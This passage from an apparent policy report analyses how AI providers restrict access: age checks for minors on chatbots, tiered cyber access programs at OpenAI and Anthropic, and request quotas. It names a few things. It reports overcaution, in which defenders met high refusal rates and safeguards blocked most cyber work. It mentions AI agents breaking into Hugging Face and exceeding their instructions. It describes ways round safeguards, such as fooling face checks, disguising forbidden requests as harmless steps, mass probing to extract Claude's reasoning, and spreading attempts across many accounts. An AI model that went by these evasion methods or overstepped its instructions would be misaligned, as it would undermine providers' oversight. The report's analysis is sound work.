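The second step is to estimate age from behavior. Character.AI built a model that judges age partly by the characters a person chooses to talk to, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, and combines this with other information. The method needs no identity document, so it can cover every account. But some adults and teenagers like the same characters, so the model can misjudge either group. A new account also has little behavior to judge, which helps blocked users who register again.

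A service can then check the user directly, either with software that estimates age from a selfie or through an outside company, such as Persona, that examines an identity document. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) describes face checks and government ID as the fallback when earlier methods are insufficient. The selfie check only has to estimate how old the person looks, whereas an ID check typically matches the face to the document and so reveals who the person is.

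The last step is an appeal, in which an adult whom the system has classed as a minor can submit a selfie or a document to regain access. Appeals correct mistakes, but minors can also use them to get in, for instance by submitting an older sibling's ID.

More error rates have been published for face-based age estimation than for other ways of checking age. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs. On a set of visa photos, the best algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best in a 2014 test. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. The Australian government's trial of age-assurance products, published in 2025, found that face estimation was less reliable for people within two or three years of the cut-off age of 16.

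An average error of three years matters little for a 40-year-old and a great deal for a 17-year-old. Providers can compensate with a buffer, treating people as adults only if they look well over 18. Suppose that estimates are correct on average and that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, which is more accurate than the best algorithm in the 2024 test. The chance that the software treats someone as an adult is then:

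| True age | If the software must estimate 18 or over | If it must estimate 21 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 17 | 31% | 2% |
| 19 | 69% | 16% |
| 25 | More than 99.9% | 98% |

The buffer keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also sends most 19-year-olds to the document check. No threshold avoids both errors, so a provider has to choose between letting in more minors and asking more adults for documents.

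Figures are scarcer for age estimates based on behavior. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose a service with that error rate has a million accounts, a tenth of them belonging to minors, and also mistakes 5% of adults for minors.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 88,000 | 12,000 |
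| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

Suppose a service has 900,000 adult accounts and 100,000 minors' accounts, and its age-estimation system wrongly restricts 5% of the adults and misses 12% of the minors. About a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If 80% of those adults appeal successfully and 10% of the restricted minors pass the same appeal with someone else's document, the number of restricted adults drops from 45,000 to 9,000, but the number of minors with adult access rises from 12,000 to 20,800. The error rate for the age estimate alone can therefore badly understate how many minors get adult access.

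If a child is classed as an adult, the child gets whatever the provider considers unsuitable for children, and nobody may notice. An adult classed as a child will notice, and must either lose the feature or hand over a face scan or a document. Handing these over carries some risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had handled them for age-related appeals. Adults who lack current ID, or who have good reasons to keep their chats separate from their names, may stop using the service.

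Face checks can also be fooled. Within days of Discord introducing them in Britain in July 2025, users found they could pass by pointing the camera at a video game character.

### What other providers do

Providers restrict minors' access to different degrees. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls, but that they could keep using its general assistant. Meta's approach is similar to Character.AI's in that both specifically restrict conversations with AI characters.

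OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT under stricter content rules, including limits on sexual, romantic or violent role play. In January 2026, it began rolling out a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings. Adults given these settings by mistake can have them removed by verifying their age through Persona.

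OpenAI leaves time limits to families. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set "quiet hours" when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. These are a firmer limit than the break reminders ChatGPT shows to everyone, but they work only if the teenager agrees to link the accounts and doesn't open another one. They are also least likely to help teenagers whose parents don't know they use the chatbot.

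Despite its approach, OpenAI has faced the same kind of lawsuit as Character.AI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company on October 14, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT coached minors toward self-harm, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026). These are allegations, but they give some reason to doubt that a teenager escapes the danger by moving from a companion app to a general assistant.

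### What the law requires

Most of the new chatbot laws ask less of providers than Character.AI imposed on itself.

| Rules | In force since | Breaks and reminders | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 5, 2025 | A notice at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Applies to all ages |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | No general duty to check age |
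| Australia's online safety codes | March 9, 2026 | None | Age checks for chatbots that can produce sexual or other restricted material |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | July 15, 2026 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | Providers must identify minors and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives |

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. An operator that never asks users' ages therefore has fewer obligations than one that checks, which discourages checking.

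A second California law, AB 1043, should narrow that gap. From January 1, 2027, makers of phone and computer operating systems must ask for the user's age during account setup on a device and pass an age bracket to apps that request it. An app developer that receives the bracket can no longer claim not to know the user's age range. The bracket will still be based on a declared age, but a parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to lie than the child does.

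The three-hour interval in the California and New York laws is long enough that someone could chat for two hours and fifty minutes every evening without seeing a reminder. China's interval is two hours, but users there can also continue after the reminder. None of the four sets a maximum number of hours, so Character.AI's two-hour allowance was stricter than any of them while it lasted.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI's announcement. The bill proposed to ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require providers to verify users' ages. Mills reports that New York and California enacted child-safety legislation on AI in October 2026.

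### Evidence from games and social media

Since nobody has published a controlled study of time limits on chatbots, the best evidence comes from other products that teenagers use heavily.

China has the strictest rules on games. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. David Zendle and colleagues studied the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They compared how common heavy play was before and after the rules took effect, using records of more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts, in games that used software from the company Unity.

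Heavy play did not fall after the rules took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show it in a given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or more as a meaningful increase, so they read this as no practical change.

The study is large and makes a substantial fall in heavy play across that part of the industry implausible, but it can't show that the rules failed with children, because the records didn't include players' ages. Suppose minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rules halved heavy play among them. The total would fall by only 10%, and a modest rise among adults over the same months could cancel that out. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the rules, and it predates the stricter 2021 version.

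The obvious explanations, that minors used adults' accounts and that some games never checked identity, apply to chatbots as well. If anything, a chatbot company is in a weaker position, because China's rules covered every game on the market, whereas Character.AI's limit covered one service.

TikTok's time limit is closer to the reminders in the American laws. In March 2023, the company gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which the teenager had to enter a passcode to continue. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported internal figures from passages that Kentucky's lawyers had failed to redact properly in a lawsuit against TikTok. In the company's own tests, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

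A minute and a half is a tiny effect for an on-screen prompt that requires a code. California's notice every three hours will probably do little to reduce time spent either, though it also serves a separate purpose by reminding users that the chatbot is not human. The effect on a few people may be larger than the average. A reminder might work better in a conversation, which has natural pauses, than in an endless stream of videos, or it might work worse if the user feels that leaving would hurt the character's feelings.

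If teenagers used a chatbot as much as they used TikTok in these figures, the average user would be under a two-hour limit, so the limit would affect only the heaviest users. They may be the right people to reach, but they are also the most motivated to find a way around the limit.

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that fail to do so. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and the figure doesn't measure how many were left without one.

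Surveys suggest that many children kept their accounts. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, polled about 1,000 Australians aged 12 to 15 in the spring of 2026. About three in five of those who had used the restricted platforms before the rule still had an active account. The poll relied on children's own reports and had no comparison group. If it is roughly right, a national ban with heavy fines left perhaps two in five of the children it targeted without an active account within a few months. That is still a minority, but a much bigger change than TikTok's prompt produced.

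A ban should be harder to sustain for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot's appeal doesn't depend on friends using it too. Each child who leaves a social media service gives the others less reason to stay. On the other hand, moving a character and its memory of past conversations to another service is harder than opening a second account, so some teenagers may not bother to start again. Australia's regulator is following several thousand children and their families for at least two years, which should give better evidence on sleep, mood and migration to other services than account totals can.

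### A ban or a limit

A time limit suits harms that grow with hours of use, such as lost sleep, but does much less to prevent harmful replies. The models that Salmani and Lewis tested often gave in within a few turns, and a two-hour daily limit still allows 120 turns at one a minute. Garcia alleged harm from an intimate relationship with a chatbot, and a user can keep up such a relationship in two hours a day.

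A daily limit for minors also requires the same age check as a ban. It is just as intrusive, and inconveniences the same adults mistaken for minors, but protects minors less. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision, while others questioned how it would verify ages. Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, had already concluded that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions.

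The objection is that some teenagers lose something they value or even need. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 for a paper published in November 2025 and found that 13% had asked a generative AI system for mental health advice. Of those, 93% said the advice had helped at least somewhat. People can find bad advice helpful, and the survey covered AI systems in general rather than companion characters. But the results suggest that a ban on all chatbots would affect many teenagers who have turned to one in distress, some of whom may have no one else to ask.

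Besides seeking support, young people experimented with characters in playful and creative ways that the ban also stopped, according to The Week's article by researchers who studied young Character.AI users. The company's replacement features preserve some of this, but a story with set choices is a poor substitute for a user's own character that can respond to anything.

A ban can also push teenagers toward providers that take less care. If a 16-year-old leaves a service with crisis resources and monitoring for an obscure app with neither, the restriction has made that teenager less safe, even though the first provider's figures will improve. How often this happens is the most important unknown in the Character.AI case. A survey of former users a few months later could have helped measure it.

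On the present evidence, the case for a ban is strongest for role play with an invented companion, where the alleged harms are most serious and a time limit addresses them least. The case is weaker for general assistants, which teenagers also use for homework and for questions they would rather not ask a parent. OpenAI keeps minors on its service under stricter rules, which at least means someone can notice a user in danger. Where a provider does end access, a daily allowance is still useful for tapering off. Character.AI used one this way, but its 27-day period is short for a teenager who has talked to the same character every day for a year.

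## Access tiers for dangerous capabilities

### One request from two kinds of user

A provider of companion chatbots may need to know only a user's age. Deciding who should get access is harder in cybersecurity, because people who repair software and people who break into it often want the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A company might send that request before fixing its own product, but a thief who had copied the code could send it too, and a good answer would list the same flaws for both.

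A filter based only on the request treats the two users alike, so it either helps the thief or hinders the company. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the leading models. An access tier adds information from outside the conversation, such as the user's identity, employer and line of work. The provider then answers some requests from approved users that it refuses from everyone else.

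OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference between access tiers with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the first level of trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, built the attack and tested it on a practice server.

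OpenAI had checked the user, but for that last request it had only the user's word about who owned the target website. All such programs share this weakness, since a qualified penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems and report the vulnerabilities) can also attack a company that never hired them.

### The steps in OpenAI's program

OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must secure their accounts before OpenAI will check their identity. OpenAI requires a paid plan, two secure ways of signing in, and at least one physical security key, a small device whose credential can't be copied. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as a security key.

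Persona, which also checks documents for OpenAI's age appeals, runs the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government ID, customer checks like those banks make, and signals such as the health of the user's device. The ID connects a real person to the account when they join, and the passkey prevents someone who steals the password from logging in later, but neither stops an approved user from misusing the access.

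Organizations go through a separate review, in which they describe their security work and name the workspace, or company account, where they will use the models. After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user must also switch it on before making a request. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders, although a separate partner program allows some of this.

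Approved users get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still monitors their use, and its systems can still block a request or send it to another model. The company had warned in April that customers might face limits if they wanted OpenAI to keep no record of their requests, or if they used its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of what they are doing (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)).

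An individual can automatically lose approval by turning off the extra account security or no longer having a qualifying key registered. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account, but must repeat the identity check and apply again to regain approval. OpenAI has also withdrawn Blue access from accounts affected by a technical fault in its own verification process, after correcting the fault. It apologized and invited the owners to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

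### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started the program, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack and described the safeguards as a precaution. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests refused, and a few invited organizations could get more permissive models.

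In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyze compiled software without the source code. OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. In June, it gave an improved version to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI planned to widen access in the following months.

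OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
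| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests because it removed only one of two layers of protection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it removed the software that screens requests but left the model's own training to refuse in place. OpenAI trained a different model to get past that training, so Red customers get a changed model as well as different conditions of use, and the tier determines who may have that model. Blue should mainly help with more routine defensive work that the screening software had been blocking, but this test doesn't measure that benefit.

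OpenAI tightened account security in stages. From June 1, it required stronger sign-in for individuals using the most permissive models. From September 1, it extended the requirement to every individual member and required a hardware key, though existing members had until October 1 to comply.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in its next model, and delayed the release. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The public version would review code and write patches but would not create working exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialized model trained to stay within the scope its user sets.

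At the end of November 2026, the tiers stood as follows.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved adults, organizations and governments | Approved organizations |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorized attacks and vulnerability research |
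| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | Only with separate approval |

Blue users can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models only if they belong to an organization with Red approval. An independent researcher can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to bring fewer refusals on Astra to Blue.

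### Anthropic's closed group

Anthropic began by withholding a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to members of a program called Project Glasswing. The founding members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organizations had access at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

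A second, less exclusive program, the Cyber Verification Program, ran alongside it and gave vetted professionals fewer refusals on Anthropic's publicly available models. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon. A check that takes only hours probably can't establish much about what someone intends to do.

In early June, Anthropic still described safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem across the industry, and expected models with similar abilities to become more common within six to 12 months (VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*). A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards would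 send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

Sending a request to an older, weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it. A defender whom the system has misjudged still gets an answer, and an attacker gets no more help than the weaker model can give. The provider doesn't have to know who either of them is. But the system still has to recognize dangerous requests, and "find vulnerabilities in my code" is equally hard to classify whether the system reroutes requests or refuses them. Anthropic has responded to this ambiguity with strict safeguards. By October, those on its generally available models would "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

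That announcement replaced the two programs with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each requires.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
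| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organizations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic's three tiers all include its most capable Mythos models but differ in what work users may do. Six months after Anthropic had reserved Mythos for about 50 organizations, a freelance bug hunter could apply for it with a passport and a selfie. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also withholds its specialized models from its lower tier.

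Applicants need stronger evidence of competence at Red Team level. An established testing firm can cite a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or similar proof of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. US drug programs certify prescribers in a comparable way, but they certify people to dispense a known product for a known purpose, whereas a penetration tester's work may differ greatly from one project to the next.

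Anthropic also limits how far access can spread. If an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, who may receive finished work but may not prompt the model. In August, Anthropic added an option for companies that only want to check their own code, letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). They get a list of flaws and suggested patches, which are much less useful for attacking someone else than unrestricted use of the model.

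### Tiers in biology

Biology has the same ambiguity, since a question about how a virus evades immunity could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a special access program that gives vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, so even a security professional in the highest tier gets no extra help with pathogens.

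Keeping access for cybersecurity and biology separate is sensible, because skill at testing networks is no evidence that someone can handle pathogen research responsibly. The case for broad early access is also weaker in biology. Defenders can often patch a software flaw within days of finding it, but developing a vaccine after identifying a dangerous mutation may take years. Fewer defenders in biology would benefit from the dangerous answers, and one mistaken approval could do more damage.

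### The US government joins the selection

Until June 2026, AI companies largely decided who got their models. That month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Both returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

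The directive barred only foreign nationals, but a provider that doesn't know its customers' nationality can hardly comply without shutting everyone out. Ordinary users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Even the American cyber defenders whom the government readmitted early, and who had the best reason to use Mythos 5, waited two weeks to get it back.

Screening by nationality is a poor substitute for the checks in the companies' own programs. Nationality is not evidence of skill or purpose, and screening by it excludes foreign maintainers of software that American companies run. The government might reply that foreign intelligence services pose the most serious threat and can supply convincing credentials. That is a reasonable argument for examining applications from abroad more closely, but it is harder to see how it justifies withdrawing a general-purpose model from sale.

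The government has kept a role since then. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with US officials, though it doesn't say what the officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant. In early November the administration was also refusing to release information about the wider AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

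### What capability tests measure

The best evidence that these models are dangerous comes from tests with the restrictions removed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes attacks on a simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The network was hardened, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models took it over without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

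The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Real attackers would usually face harder conditions. Still, a price of $168 would deter very few of them, so keeping them out depends more on the access conditions.

Such a test measures what someone could do with unrestricted access. To find out what a tier prevents, we also need to know how many attackers it keeps out and what they can do instead:

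Harm prevented = attackers kept out × (harm each would do with the restricted model − harm each does with the next best tool)

Suppose 1,000 attackers want the model and the tier stops 900 of them. Each would do 10 units of harm with the model and 8 with the next best tool, so the tier prevents 1,800 of the 10,000 units the attackers could have done together. If the next best tool allowed only 2 units, the same tier would prevent 7,200. The institute's result is mainly evidence about how much harm an attacker could do with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence about how much they could do with the next best tool, because it suggests that an attacker limited to models of that generation would be far worse off on hardened networks.

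In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to estimate Anthropic's lead. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, keeping Mythos Preview from attackers mainly limited their ability to exploit flaws, and this benefit would have shrunk over roughly seven months as other models caught up. Anthropic itself forecast a similar period of six to 12 months.

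OpenAI's completion rates come closer to measuring the effect of a tier, because they compare the same requests at different levels of access. The fall from 95% to 1.5% is large, but the test made each request openly. An attacker might divide a forbidden task into steps that look harmless or pretend to be working on their own system. OpenAI also compared different models, so the figures reflect training as well as access. A better test would give skilled attackers ordinary accounts and Blue accounts, let them try to disguise forbidden requests, and count how many completed a full attack.

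Verification can also fail, and intruders can bypass it. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people without permission had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating.

The more organizations have access, the more likely it is that at least one will let an intruder in. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting one in, the chance that at least one would do so in a year would be about 39% for 50 organizations and 87% for 200. Both companies' rules on security keys and short-lived credentials are meant to lower the chance for each member. Neither company has published how often approved accounts are stolen or misused, which would probably be the best measure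 of whether vetting works. That count should also include fraudulent applications.

Vetting users also does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", and Android Central reports that the company tightened its own development process after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An honest penetration tester could start an agent that then attacks the wrong network. OpenAI's defenses against this include a mode that adds a separate review of an agent's riskier actions before it takes them, and advice to run security work in isolated environments.

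### Giving defenders a head start

The main argument for tiers is that attackers will eventually get equally strong models, so defenders should repair their software before then. On the day of the Mythos announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison made this case in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare, given that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

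A head start helps defenders only if they finish the repairs. Six months into Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Flaws had become easy to find, but the work that follows was still difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

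These figures weaken the argument but don't refute it. The ledger may miss repairs, some flaws matter much more than others, and 217 fixes are better than none. But the figures suggest that more people to write and check patches would help more than a longer head start. Anthropic seems to agree, since its October program offers engineers to infrastructure operators and free scans to open-source projects. The scans could lengthen the queue unless maintainers get help with repairs.

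Early access also creates a risk that a simple model of attackers racing defenders leaves out. Once a defender publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then target everyone who has not installed it. Large technology companies can update quickly, but a hospital or a water company may take months. It gains little from Google finding a flaw in April if its own systems are still unpatched in October.

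### Who gets to choose the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes an objection to access tiers that worries much of the security industry. Companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. If one of two rival security firms gets a strong model six months before the other, it can find more flaws and win more clients, and the AI company does not have to explain why it chose that firm.

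OpenAI made a version of this objection itself in April, when it wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. Its present program is less open than that suggests. Individuals can't apply for Red, and one factor OpenAI considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which leaves a lot to judgment. In a headline quoted by AppSec Santa, TechCrunch had mocked an earlier OpenAI restriction for coming after the company had "dissed" Anthropic over Mythos.

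The companies can answer that somebody has to choose who gets access, because releasing the model to everyone would also help attackers, and withholding it from everyone would leave defenders with weaker tools. Anthropic's published list of accepted evidence is also a clear improvement on how it selected its first partners, because an applicant can see what is missing and try again after seven days. Applicants who cannot get a higher tier immediately receive the lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it.

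That answer works less well for some applicants. A new testing firm can't show that it has been registered for a year, however skilled its staff. A gifted researcher who works alone can't get access to either company's offensive tier through the normal application. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Maintainers of open-source software, which nearly everyone relies on, often have no security team and no time to apply.

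Confidentiality obligations can also keep organizations out. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade of closer surveillance for fewer filters. A consultancy that has promised its clients secrecy may have to refuse those terms. The rule is reasonable because a provider can't detect misuse in records it doesn't have. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement in which eligible organizations would keep the data on cloud systems they control.

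Partner programs can reach some of those left out. OpenAI lets approved security companies build Blue or Red access into products and services, so a small business can benefit without passing its own review. But the business then depends on the vendors OpenAI has selected, and those vendors gain another advantage over rivals still waiting for approval. An outside body would be better placed to make these choices if it published the criteria, heard appeals and had no security products to sell. For now, applicants who fail OpenAI's identity check can't ask its support staff to overrule the result or explain which check went wrong.

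## Request quotas, duplicate accounts and substitute models

### What a quota can slow down

Developers can set a request quota without vetting customers, but how much it helps depends on the type of misuse. A propaganda campaign needs thousands of posts, so halving its request rate roughly halves its output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest frequency limits for such cases and output filters for dangerous biological or chemical designs. An attacker may need only one such design, which a quota would not block.

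A quota can still protect against someone who needs only one answer, provided the model nearly always refuses. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds with probability 0.001, regardless of earlier attempts, and the quota is 50 a day. The attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average, which take 20 days. The actual time varies widely, with a 5% chance of success on the first day and a 63% chance within 20 days.

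The delay gives the provider time to notice the attack. If a reviewer examines the account after two days, the attacker will have made 100 attempts and had about a 10% chance of succeeding by then.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. With one account and a quota of 50 requests a day, the search would have taken at least 240 days. After that, the quota would have limited only how much the lab could extract.

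### Quotas for capacity and quotas for safety

Providers set many of their quotas to manage cost and capacity. For example, Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing power from SpaceX, according to a notice beside Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Such limits can be far too loose to slow an attacker. The lowest of the Anthropic customer tiers allows 50 requests per minute, which cuts the average wait in the example from 20 days to 20 minutes. The highest tier allows 4,000 per minute, which cuts it to 15 seconds. Limits on the amount of text might slow an attacker sooner, but providers set those with capacity in mind too.

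A provider setting a quota for safety would base it on how many attempts a misuse takes and how much time its reviewers need. It would have no reason to raise the limit when new chips arrive or a customer pays more, though it might raise it for a customer whose identity it has checked. If the same quota also serves to manage capacity or pricing, the provider should record both purposes. Otherwise it may remove a safeguard by accident, as the company does in O'Brien and colleagues' hourly-limit scenario.

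### Counting accounts instead of people

With 20 accounts, the attacker in the example can make 1,000 attempts a day, and the average wait drops from 20 days to one. A quota is therefore only as effective as the check on who holds each account.

Detection helps, especially if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Suppose the provider has a 10% chance each day of catching any one account that makes these attempts, and bans the accounts it catches at the end of the day.

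| Attacker's accounts | What the provider bans | Chance that the attacker succeeds before losing every account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That account | 34% |
| 20 | Only the accounts it catches | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | All 20 as soon as it catches one | 66% |

Linking the accounts removes much but not all of the advantage of having 20. The figures also assume that the attacker can't replace a banned account. An attacker who can replace banned accounts will eventually succeed. Using one account at a time, they would lose only about two first.

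Several people can also share one account. Anthropic found an account that looked like a single user but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. An account quota counts all these customers' use together, and banning the account cuts off every one of them.

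In another case, criminals stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Such thieves use the victim's quota, which may be large, and the provider can't cut them off without interrupting the victim's service.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

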